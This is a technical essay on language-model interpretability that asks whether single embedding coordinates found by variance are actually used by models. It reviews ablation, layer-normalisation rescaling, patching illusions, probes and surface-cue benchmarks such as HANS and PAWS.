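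The average score is rarely exactly zero, and a coordinate with a tiny weight can't overcome even a small offset. Measuring how much of the score gap is left removes the ambiguity.

Fukuhata and Kano's experiment on BERT comes closest to this test on GLUE. They got 94.2% on SST-2 from two coordinates. This is better evidence that the model uses those coordinates than a newly fitted threshold would be, because the model's own head made the predictions. The experiment doesn't measure how much the two coordinates contribute when the other 766 are present.

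### Removing a large coordinate rescales the others

Zeroing a large coordinate inside the network can cause damage even if the coordinate carries no information. The reason is layer normalisation, which for each token subtracts the mean μ of its coordinates and divides by their standard deviation σ:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ.

The layer then applies each coordinate's gain and constant. (A tiny number added to the variance prevents division by zero.)

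Suppose one coordinate of a vector is 100 for every input, and the other 767 average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation over all 768 is about 3.7, so normalisation divides every coordinate by about 3.7. If a researcher sets the large coordinate to zero before normalisation, the standard deviation falls to about 1, and the other 767 normalised values are about 3.7 times as large as they would have been.

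Suppose the head gives the large coordinate a weight of zero and predicts "positive" when the contribution of the other coordinates exceeds 1. A review with a contribution of 0.5 gets the label "negative". Ablating the large coordinate raises the contribution to 1.87 and changes the label to "positive", even though that coordinate was the same for every review and the head didn't use it.

Replacing the coordinate with its mean would have had no effect here, because its value never varied. For coordinates that vary, a researcher can also hold μ and σ at their original values while changing the coordinate. Removing a few ordinary coordinates is not an adequate control, because they are too small to change σ much.

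GPT-2's sentence embedding is the best place to test the coordinate that Rudman and colleagues thresholded. The embedding comes after the last normalisation, so changing one coordinate there doesn't rescale the others.

### Two views of outlier dimensions

Rudman and colleagues cite earlier ablation studies as evidence that outlier dimensions matter for downstream tasks. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) identified two such coordinates in BERT, 308 and 381, by their unusually large gains and constants in the normalisation steps rather than by variance. After fine-tuning BERT on GLUE, they set the gain and constant to zero for one or both coordinates in all 12 layers. The table shows the full model's scores and the change in points after each ablation.

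| | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.5 | 90.6 | 61.7 | 87.2 | 89.8 |
| Without 308 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −7.2 | −10.5 | −1.0 |
| Without 381 | −3.4 | −7.3 | −5.0 | −4.6 | −10.8 |
| Without both | −20.8 | −12.2 | −10.0 | −8.6 | −13.0 |
| Without a random pair of other coordinates | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| Without both from before fine-tuning | −1.7 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

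The fine-tuned network clearly depends on these two coordinates, but the results don't show that either encodes the label. On SST-2, the losses from removing each coordinate alone add up to only 4.0 points, while removing both lowers the score by 20.8. Each coordinate may be able to substitute for the other, or removing both may rescale the remaining coordinates much more than removing one does. On MRPC, removing both lowers the score less than removing coordinate 308 alone, which is hard to explain if both hold information about the label.

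The last row shows that BERT can learn all five tasks nearly as well without the two coordinates. Removing them seriously hurts performance only when the rest of the network was trained with them.

Timkey and van Schijndel reached a different view by zeroing one coordinate in one layer at a time in pre-trained models and measuring how much the probabilities of predicted words changed. In GPT-2's final layer, three coordinates account for about 97% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens, but removing them hardly changed the predictions. Removing XLNet's dominant coordinate also had a tiny effect. In BERT, there was less of a mismatch between the coordinates' contribution to similarity and their effect on predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that these coordinates do not drive model behaviour, although they note that removing them often has more effect than removing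 ordinary ones.

Much of this disagreement comes from where each team intervened. Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed BERT's outlier weights in the last layer alone, which did not disrupt word prediction, but the loss grew as they included earlier layers. An outlier dimension can therefore have a large effect in earlier layers but little effect in the last one. In a large version of GPT-2, removing one coordinate throughout the network raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, while removing six increased perplexity (the exponential of the loss) more than 300-fold.

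Neither study took a model fine-tuned for classification and changed a coordinate in its last layer alone. The damage in BERT includes effects on all its layers, and the small effects in GPT-2 were on word prediction, which the fine-tuned classifier no longer does. The two studies therefore don't show whether GPT-2's sentiment decisions depend on its principal outlier dimension.

### Selective units and removable information

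The gap between readability and importance also appears outside outlier dimensions. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos et al., 2018) tested whether image classifiers rely on units that respond mainly to one class. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, a unit's class selectivity had a correlation of −0.428 with the damage from removing it, so removing more selective units did less damage on average. Each unit here was a whole feature map, the output of one filter applied across the image. Early layers accounted for most of the correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

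Redundancy makes these results hard to interpret. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that a follow-up study confirmed the finding for single units, but that selectivity appeared to help when researchers removed more and more units together. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by penalising class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that their networks did not need selective units to perform well. But a network can use selective units without needing them, so this experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary trained network uses them.

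In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2022) similarly distinguish information that neurons encode from information that the model uses. The usual method ranks neurons with a probe and then evaluates the ranking with the same probe. A good result can come from either a good probe or a good ranking, and neither shows that the model uses the top-ranked neurons. They argue for also testing rankings by intervening on the model.

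Amnesic probing handles redundancy by removing a property wherever a linear classifier can find it. Elazar and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to predict a linguistic property from BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until new classifiers could no longer predict the property. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. The properties that were easy to predict from the activations were not necessarily the ones whose removal hurt word prediction most. Canby and colleagues (2025) add that such a removal should be complete, leaving no trace of the property, and selective, leaving other information intact.

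This method wouldn't show which coordinate the model uses to predict the label from a fine-tuned sentence embedding. If no linear classifier could recover the label, the model's own linear head couldn't either, so accuracy would collapse. That would confirm only that the head depends on label information.

Tigges and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example of a readable direction that affects a model's decisions. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, they found a direction that separates positive from negative text in pre-trained models. When they removed it while a model classified sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. A model that started at 80% accuracy would fall to about 57%.

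Removing the direction only at commas accounted for 36 of those 76 percentage points. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have collected information there from other words. The experiment is evidence that the model causally uses one direction. But that direction combines many coordinates, and the researchers removed it inside the network, so the experiment provides little evidence about a single last-layer coordinate.

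### The dispute over subspace patching

Swapping part of an activation between examples is known as activation patching. It can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) made this objection to patching along a chosen direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

In a toy example with three coordinates, coordinate a is +1 or −1 according to the label but has a head weight of 0. Coordinate b has a head weight of 2 but is always zero. Coordinate c also encodes the label and has a head weight of 1, so the model's decision depends only on c.

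Next, we patch along the direction halfway between a and b. A positive example has (a, b) = (1, 0), and a negative one has (−1, 0). Their projections on this direction differ by √2. Moving the negative example by √2 along the direction adds 1 to both coordinates, which gives (0, 1). Its score changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = +1, and the prediction flips.

Patching a or b alone would have no effect, because the head doesn't use a and the value of b never varies. Patching the combined direction has an effect because it uses the label information in a to activate b, which is dormant on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report examples in language models.

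Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this definition is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also argued that the practical examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree mainly about when to call such a direction an illusion. Both accept that a patched direction can have components that play different roles in the network.

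The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output. A coordinate chosen for its variance is not selected this way, but it can still mislead. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value and the head gives them weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions normally cancel, but swapping only one breaks the cancellation and can flip the answer. The head's weights would reveal this, since the two coordinates have equal and opposite shares of the score gap.

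### The same information can matter in one layer and not another

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared patching with probes in a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and gives each patch a token, and it has a separate classification token for the whole image. The images contained one to ten black shapes, and the model counted them perfectly.

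By the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count from the classification token with over 90% accuracy. But replacing that token with one from an image with a different count changed the prediction only when the replacement was made in the final layers. A plausible explanation is that attention keeps updating the token after the middle layers and overwrites an earlier replacement.

For the object tokens, the pattern was reversed. In the middle layers, a probe predicted the count from them poorly, yet patching one of them from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the model's prediction from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate, but patching the tokens no longer had an effect. After the last layer, patching them can't affect the prediction of a standard classifier, which takes only the classification token as input. Those object tokens are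 a real example of the toy model's h₁.

The evidence for weak readability in the middle layers is less certain. The probe was trained on only 750 images, with ten classes and 768 coordinates, so it may have missed information that was present. Patching also transferred the count imperfectly. When the researchers removed two of three objects and restored the remaining object's token from the original image, the prediction rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3.

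These experiments replaced whole token vectors, so they don't show which coordinates mattered. But they support testing a coordinate in the layer where it scored well. In the final layer of the counting model, the count could be decoded from the classification token, and replacing that token's vector changed the model's output. The embedding coordinates that Rudman and colleagues tested also come from the last layer, so later attention can't overwrite them, although the head may not use all of them.

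### A probe's weights can point to the wrong features

Even when a probe's direction affects the model's output, the probe may not show which parts of that direction matter. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told the model to answer deceptively about factual statements and started with a truth probe whose direction already had a causal effect on the model's behaviour. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features.

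One ranking ordered the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and another by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in each feature. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, about 20 times as many as chance would produce, but the correlation between the full rankings was only 0.10.

Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both measures changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both measures changed 27%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so broken output didn't cause the changes.

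Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for the output's sensitivity to them, which made a larger effect likely. When they ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for those found only by the probe. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the output, contrary to what the paper's title suggests.

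The mismatch arises partly because a feature can align closely with the probe but almost never be active, so removing it changes very little. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both alignment and activity, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% when they chose by alignment alone. Similarly, a large weight in a linear head has little effect if its coordinate hardly varies.

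### Readable, shared or causal

A coordinate can also predict one property because it represents a related one. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a study of arithmetic in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. In 23 × 17 = 391, the answer ends in 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. A probe that reads the answer's last digit may therefore be reading the product of the factors' last digits.

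They tested four separate claims about each concept:

- A probe can read the concept from the activations.
- The activations form a particular shape, such as a helix.
- The shape belongs to this concept and doesn't come from a related one.
- Changing the activations along that shape affects the model's answer.

To test the third claim, they removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shapes again. To test the fourth, they replaced the relevant part of the activation with its mean or with the value from another problem, and compared the effect with that of replacing random subspaces of the same size. They acknowledge that this control doesn't rule out the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described.

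A concept was readable in 89% of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. Of the 1,330 cases that received a verdict on the third claim (counting three ways of preparing the activations separately), only 46 met the criteria for all four claims. Many more cases failed the third claim than the fourth: only 19% of the shapes belonged to the concept under test, while about 42% had a causal effect above the threshold. The low total is therefore not strong evidence that models ignore most readable information.

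The effect was about as common for shapes from related concepts as for shapes from the concept itself. A successful intervention can therefore show that a direction matters without showing that the researcher has named it correctly. At layer 4, removing the directions found by the probe changed average accuracy by less than two points, while in most combinations of model and task, the largest effects came from the middle layer.

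### One-dimensional directions with and without an effect

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a single direction in their activations. They took models trained on both text and images and computed the direction by subtracting the average activation for images from the average for text. Then they removed each activation's projection on this direction while the models solved text-only problems. If the direction carries spatial information that the models use, removing it should harm performance on spatial problems more than on logic problems.

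BAGEL, one of the models, has separate paths for understanding and generating images. A probe on the single direction from the understanding path reached 73% accuracy, clearly above random directions. But removing that direction reduced performance on logic problems slightly more than on spatial problems, though the difference was not statistically significant. This result rules out a clear spatial role for the direction, but it doesn't prove that removing it had no effect.

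The direction from the generation path did have the expected effect. Removing half of each activation's projection onto it reduced accuracy on the spatial task by 16.8 points more than on the logic task.

In Chameleon-7B, the probe was most accurate in the same layer where removing the direction did the most damage. Removing it there lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on a task that requires following directions, but raised accuracy by 5.6 points on true-or-false logical expressions. Removing other directions that carried a similar amount of the activation's energy (its squared length) did not produce this selective loss, so the size of the change alone can't explain it.

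After the average activation was subtracted, the direction in that layer held only 0.14% of the energy, so a search by variance could easily have missed it. By contrast, the dominant coordinate in XLNet had an enormous value but almost no influence on word prediction. Large coordinates are convenient candidates for testing, but a coordinate's size is weak evidence of whether the model uses it.

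## Does the coordinate track the task or a surface cue in the dataset?

Simple cues such as emotive words and shared vocabulary predict many GLUE labels, so accuracy on GLUE can't show whether a coordinate tracks the task or a surface cue. BERT fine-tuned on the paraphrase task QQP gets 90.5% of ordinary pairs right, but only 33.5% of pairs that contain nearly the same words in a different order. A coordinate could drive that model's decisions and still represent word overlap instead of meaning. Nobody seems to have tested whether a single coordinate can classify pairs like these.

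### Cues that predict GLUE labels

In SST-2, the obvious surface cue is an emotive word. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) found in *Out of Order* that the polarity of one salient word predicts the label of the whole sentence at least 60% of the time. That isn't far above the 50% expected by chance on a balanced task, but most reviews contain more than one such word.

In the paraphrase tasks, the cue is how many words the two texts share. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) counted about 1,000 QQP pairs whose two questions contain the same words. About 80% of those are paraphrases, compared with 37% of all QQP pairs. Overlap should be a weaker cue in QNLI because of how its creators filtered the pairs.

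Zhang and his co-authors also measured how well vocabulary alone predicts the QQP labels. Their bag-of-words model represents each question as a vector of its words and pairs of neighbouring words, and predicts "yes" if the cosine similarity of the two vectors is above 0.5. It scored 83.2%. Rudman and colleagues found that the highest-variance coordinate scored higher than this in only three of the eight models: GPT-2 (86.91%), Pythia-160M (85.77%) and ALBERT (85.37%).

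GPT-2's coordinate looks less impressive when compared with the bag-of-words baseline. It keeps 91% of the full model's gain over majority guessing, but only about 60% of the full model's gain over bag-of-words. The second figure is rough because the bag-of-words score comes from a different test split. Scoring above this baseline suggests that a coordinate carries more than information about which words appear, although a lower score doesn't show that it carries that information.

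For the other tasks, shuffling words gives an indirect estimate. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, took examples that each model had labelled correctly, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. They used equal numbers of examples from both classes, so the accuracy of a model that depended entirely on word order should drop from 100% to about 50%.

In the table, the implied accuracy is the share of correct answers that remain correct after shuffling, multiplied by the average accuracy of the same three encoders in the GLUE experiment. All figures are percentages.

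| Task | Correct after shuffling | Correct after swapping two nouns | Implied accuracy on shuffled text | GPT-2, highest-variance coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 97.8 | 78 | 91.7 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 94.3 | 82 | 85.9 |
| RTE | 75.7 | 85.9 | 52 | 59.7 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 96.5 | 72 | 74.1 |
| QQP | 83.2 | 86.9 | 75 | 86.9 |

The implied accuracies probably underestimate the accuracy achievable from vocabulary alone, because these models had no training on shuffled text. On QQP, for example, the bag-of-words model reaches 83.2%, well above the implied 75%. Even so, the accuracy of GPT-2's coordinate is only two points above the implied accuracy on MRPC and four points above on QNLI. The 14-point gap on SST-2 is harder to explain by vocabulary alone.

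Models can use word order when the task demands it. On CoLA, where the task is to judge grammar, shuffling reduced accuracy to 50.7%.

An unchanged answer can still be correct. A review containing "thrilling" still sounds positive when its words are out of order, and swapping two nouns rarely changes a review's sentiment. The QQP result is stronger evidence of a surface cue. One swap produced the question "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?", which doesn't paraphrase any sensible question. A model that rejected all such questions would have scored about 50% after the swaps, but the actual score was 86.9%.

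### Tests in which the cue misleads

A better test uses well-formed sentences for which the cue gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built an entailment dataset called HANS. In every example, all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of "The actor paid the judge" but does not entail it.

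McCoy and colleagues trained four models, including BERT, on the entailment task MNLI and tested them on HANS. All four were almost always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't, most of their accuracies were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Half of the HANS examples are true entailments, so overall accuracy would hide much of this failure.

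The training data made BERT more likely to mistake word overlap for entailment. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI pairs in which complete overlap goes with entailment and only 261 in which it doesn't. They also point to earlier evidence that BERT does well at subject–verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. BERT therefore seems to have had relevant grammatical information that it didn't use when judging entailment.

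PAWS is the equivalent test for paraphrase. For the QQP version, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rearrange the words of real questions into new, fluent questions, and five people judged whether each pair had the same meaning. One example is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP | PAWS, after training on QQP and PAWS |
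|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 |

Always answering "yes" on the PAWS pairs from QQP would be right about 31% of the time, because that is the share that are paraphrases. BERT is barely more accurate than that until it has trained on about 12,000 PAWS pairs. This extra training did not lower its accuracy on ordinary QQP. The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing from the same pairs.

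The usual test for sentiment is to edit a sentence slightly so that its correct label changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed building sets of such edits around existing test examples. An invented example for SST-2 is the pair "The plot makes sense" and "The plot makes no sense". If a coordinate tracks sentiment, adding "no" should move its value across the threshold. If it mostly tracks emotive words, "This is a good film" and "This is not a good film" may fall on the same side.

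The HANS and PAWS figures are from 2019 and are not evidence about current language models. They matter here because the GLUE experiment used BERT and other small models.

### One coordinate with several apparent meanings

A coordinate can also seem to mean different things in different datasets. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied coordinates (which they call neurons) of BERT's last-layer classification vector, without fine-tuning the model. For each coordinate, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in a dataset.

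On QQP, the top sentences for coordinate 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On QNLI, they were historical statements that began with a date. On a collection of novels, several of them described a character taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who looked at only one dataset could have given the coordinate a convincing but wrong label.

Across four datasets, the BERT coordinates examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. BERT's coordinates were therefore no easier to interpret than random directions.

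Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. Each dataset occupies its own region of the embedding space, so the highest values in different datasets come from different parts of that space. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to have something in common. The annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there.

They also checked whether a word's frequency steadily rose or fell along a coordinate. In any single dataset, it did for 23% to 30% of the pairs of word and coordinate, but only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. So some coordinates have a consistent relationship with particular words, but most of the trends depend on the dataset.

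Ten sentences with extreme values on a coordinate are little evidence about the middle of its range, where a cut-off usually falls. So the study doesn't show that Rudman and colleagues' thresholds would fail on other data. But it does suggest that if a new dataset lies in a different region of activation space, all of a coordinate's values may shift, and a fixed cut-off may end up in the wrong place.

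### Skill neurons on adversarial text

The closest evidence on single units comes from skill neurons, feed-forward neurons whose activations predict a label when a frozen model receives trained prompts. Wang and colleagues, who first described skill neurons, report that these neurons typically don't respond selectively to a task's keywords. This makes it less likely that they track keywords, the simplest surface cue, but they could still respond to word overlap.

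In *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, Ackermann and Ohmer (2023) trained prompts for RoBERTa and for T5, an encoder-decoder model. They tested the prompts on AdvGLUE, which alters GLUE examples with typos, synonyms, distracting text and other changes that should not change the correct answer. AdvGLUE therefore tests whether a model reacts to irrelevant changes, which is the opposite problem from ignoring the relevant changes in PAWS.

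| Task | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, original | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1 | 37.2 | 88.7 | 59.2 |
| QNLI | 90.4 | 45.1 | 92.4 | 60.1 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 45.4 |

RoBERTa's 98.7% on SST-2 is surprisingly high, since Wang and colleagues got 91.8% with the same model and method. T5 looks more robust than RoBERTa, but its 59.2% on adversarial QQP is about the same as always giving the more common answer, which is right 59% of the time. The comparison is also unfair to RoBERTa, because AdvGLUE's attacks were designed against models based on BERT and RoBERTa.

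Ackermann and Ohmer ranked the neurons by accuracy on the original data and again on the adversarial data. The correlations between the two rankings were 0.57 to 0.84 in T5 and −0.01 to 0.07 in RoBERTa. Setting T5's original skill neurons to zero also hurt its performance on adversarial QQP and QNLI more than zeroing random neurons did, but this was not true of RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that a model may be more robust if it keeps using the same skill neurons on adversarial text.

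The near-zero correlations don't prove that RoBERTa's skill neurons stopped following its answers. A neuron that copied the model's answer perfectly would be 45.1% accurate on adversarial QNLI, the same as RoBERTa. The ranking method allows the rule to be reversed, which gives 54.9%, hardly better than a useless neuron. The neuron would therefore lose its high rank even though it still copied the model's answer.

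The experiment also doesn't measure how well a fixed rule transfers, because Ackermann and Ohmer kept the cut-offs from the original data but re-ranked the neurons using the adversarial labels. To separate a neuron's failure from the model's, they would have needed to fix the neuron, the cut-off and the class assigned to each side of it, then compare the neuron's answers with the model's.

### Simplified models can fail on new data

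Replacing a full embedding with one coordinate is an extreme way to simplify a model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how well milder simplifications work on new kinds of data. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences such as "([]){}", then simplified the vectors that determine which positions the second attention layer attends to.

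Four dimensions of these vectors were enough to reproduce nearly all of the original model's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Another simplification, which made the layer attend to only one position at a time, slightly outperformed the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. So a simplified model that agrees with the original on familiar data can do worse or better than the original on new data.

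Similar gaps appeared when models trained on Java code predicted code in other programming languages. The gaps were smaller when many local clues contributed to a prediction. By analogy, a sentiment coordinate might transfer better than a paraphrase coordinate, since a review often contains several clues to its sentiment, but nobody has tested this.

### Testing a QQP coordinate on PAWS

The missing experiment would choose a coordinate on QQP and test it on PAWS without further adjustment. It needs two versions of the same model, one fine-tuned on QQP alone and one on both QQP and PAWS. With BERT, the first would get roughly a third of the PAWS pairs right and the second about 85%. The first version can't show whether a coordinate fails where the full model succeeds, because the full model also gets most PAWS pairs wrong.

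For each version, the researcher would use held-out QQP pairs to choose the coordinate, the cut-off and which side of the cut-off counts as a duplicate. The researcher would then apply that rule unchanged to the 677 pairs in the PAWS-QQP development set, since PAWS-QQP has no separate test set. The source questions for these pairs come from QQP, so the fine-tuning data should exclude them. With 677 pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is below two percentage points.

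| Model on PAWS | Coordinate on PAWS | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | It reads the model's answer, or the same cue that misleads the model |
| Holds | Fails | It reads a cue that matched the answer on QQP |
| Holds | Holds | It reads the model's answer, or something closer to paraphrase than word overlap |
| Fails | Holds | It carries task information that the classification head doesn't use properly |

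If the coordinate and the model fail on the same pairs, the errors likely share a cause. The coordinate is computed from earlier layers, so if those layers represent a reordered question as a paraphrase, a coordinate that encodes their result will be wrong too. But a coordinate that only measured word overlap would also give "yes" for nearly every PAWS pair. High agreement doesn't rule this out, since two independent rules that each give "yes" 95% of the time agree on about 90% of pairs.

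The version trained on PAWS can distinguish these explanations. A coordinate that tracks the model's answer should now score close to 85%, while one that tracks overlap should stay near the bag-of-words model's 30%. On ordinary QQP, the researcher could also look at pairs with high overlap that the model classifies as non-duplicates. If the coordinate tracks the model's answer, thresholding it should give these pairs the same label.

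If the coordinate misclassifies examples that the model still gets right, the model must be using other information. The search probably selected the coordinate because overlap usually coincides with the correct answer on QQP. In that case, overlap is mainly a shortcut for the observer reading the coordinate, rather than for the model. The head might still give the coordinate some weight while other coordinates correct its errors, so only an intervention could show that the model ignores it.

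Before concluding that the coordinate has failed, the researcher should check whether its values have shifted. Suppose paraphrases average 2 and other pairs −2 on QQP, with the cut-off at 0. If the averages on PAWS are 5 and 1, the rule will label nearly every pair a paraphrase and score about 31%, but a cut-off at 3 would separate the classes as well as before. A measure that depends only on the order of the values would show that the classes are still separable. Moving the cut-off would not fully fix BERT's own failure on PAWS, because BERT also ranks the pairs poorly. Its area under the precision–recall curve, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 35.1%, compared with about 31% for a random ranking.

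If both the coordinate and the model stay accurate on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions, word overlap alone can't explain the coordinate's accuracy. That accuracy could still depend on some other pattern in Quora questions. Zhang and colleagues also made PAWS pairs from Wikipedia sentences, and applying the same coordinate and threshold to those would be a harder test.
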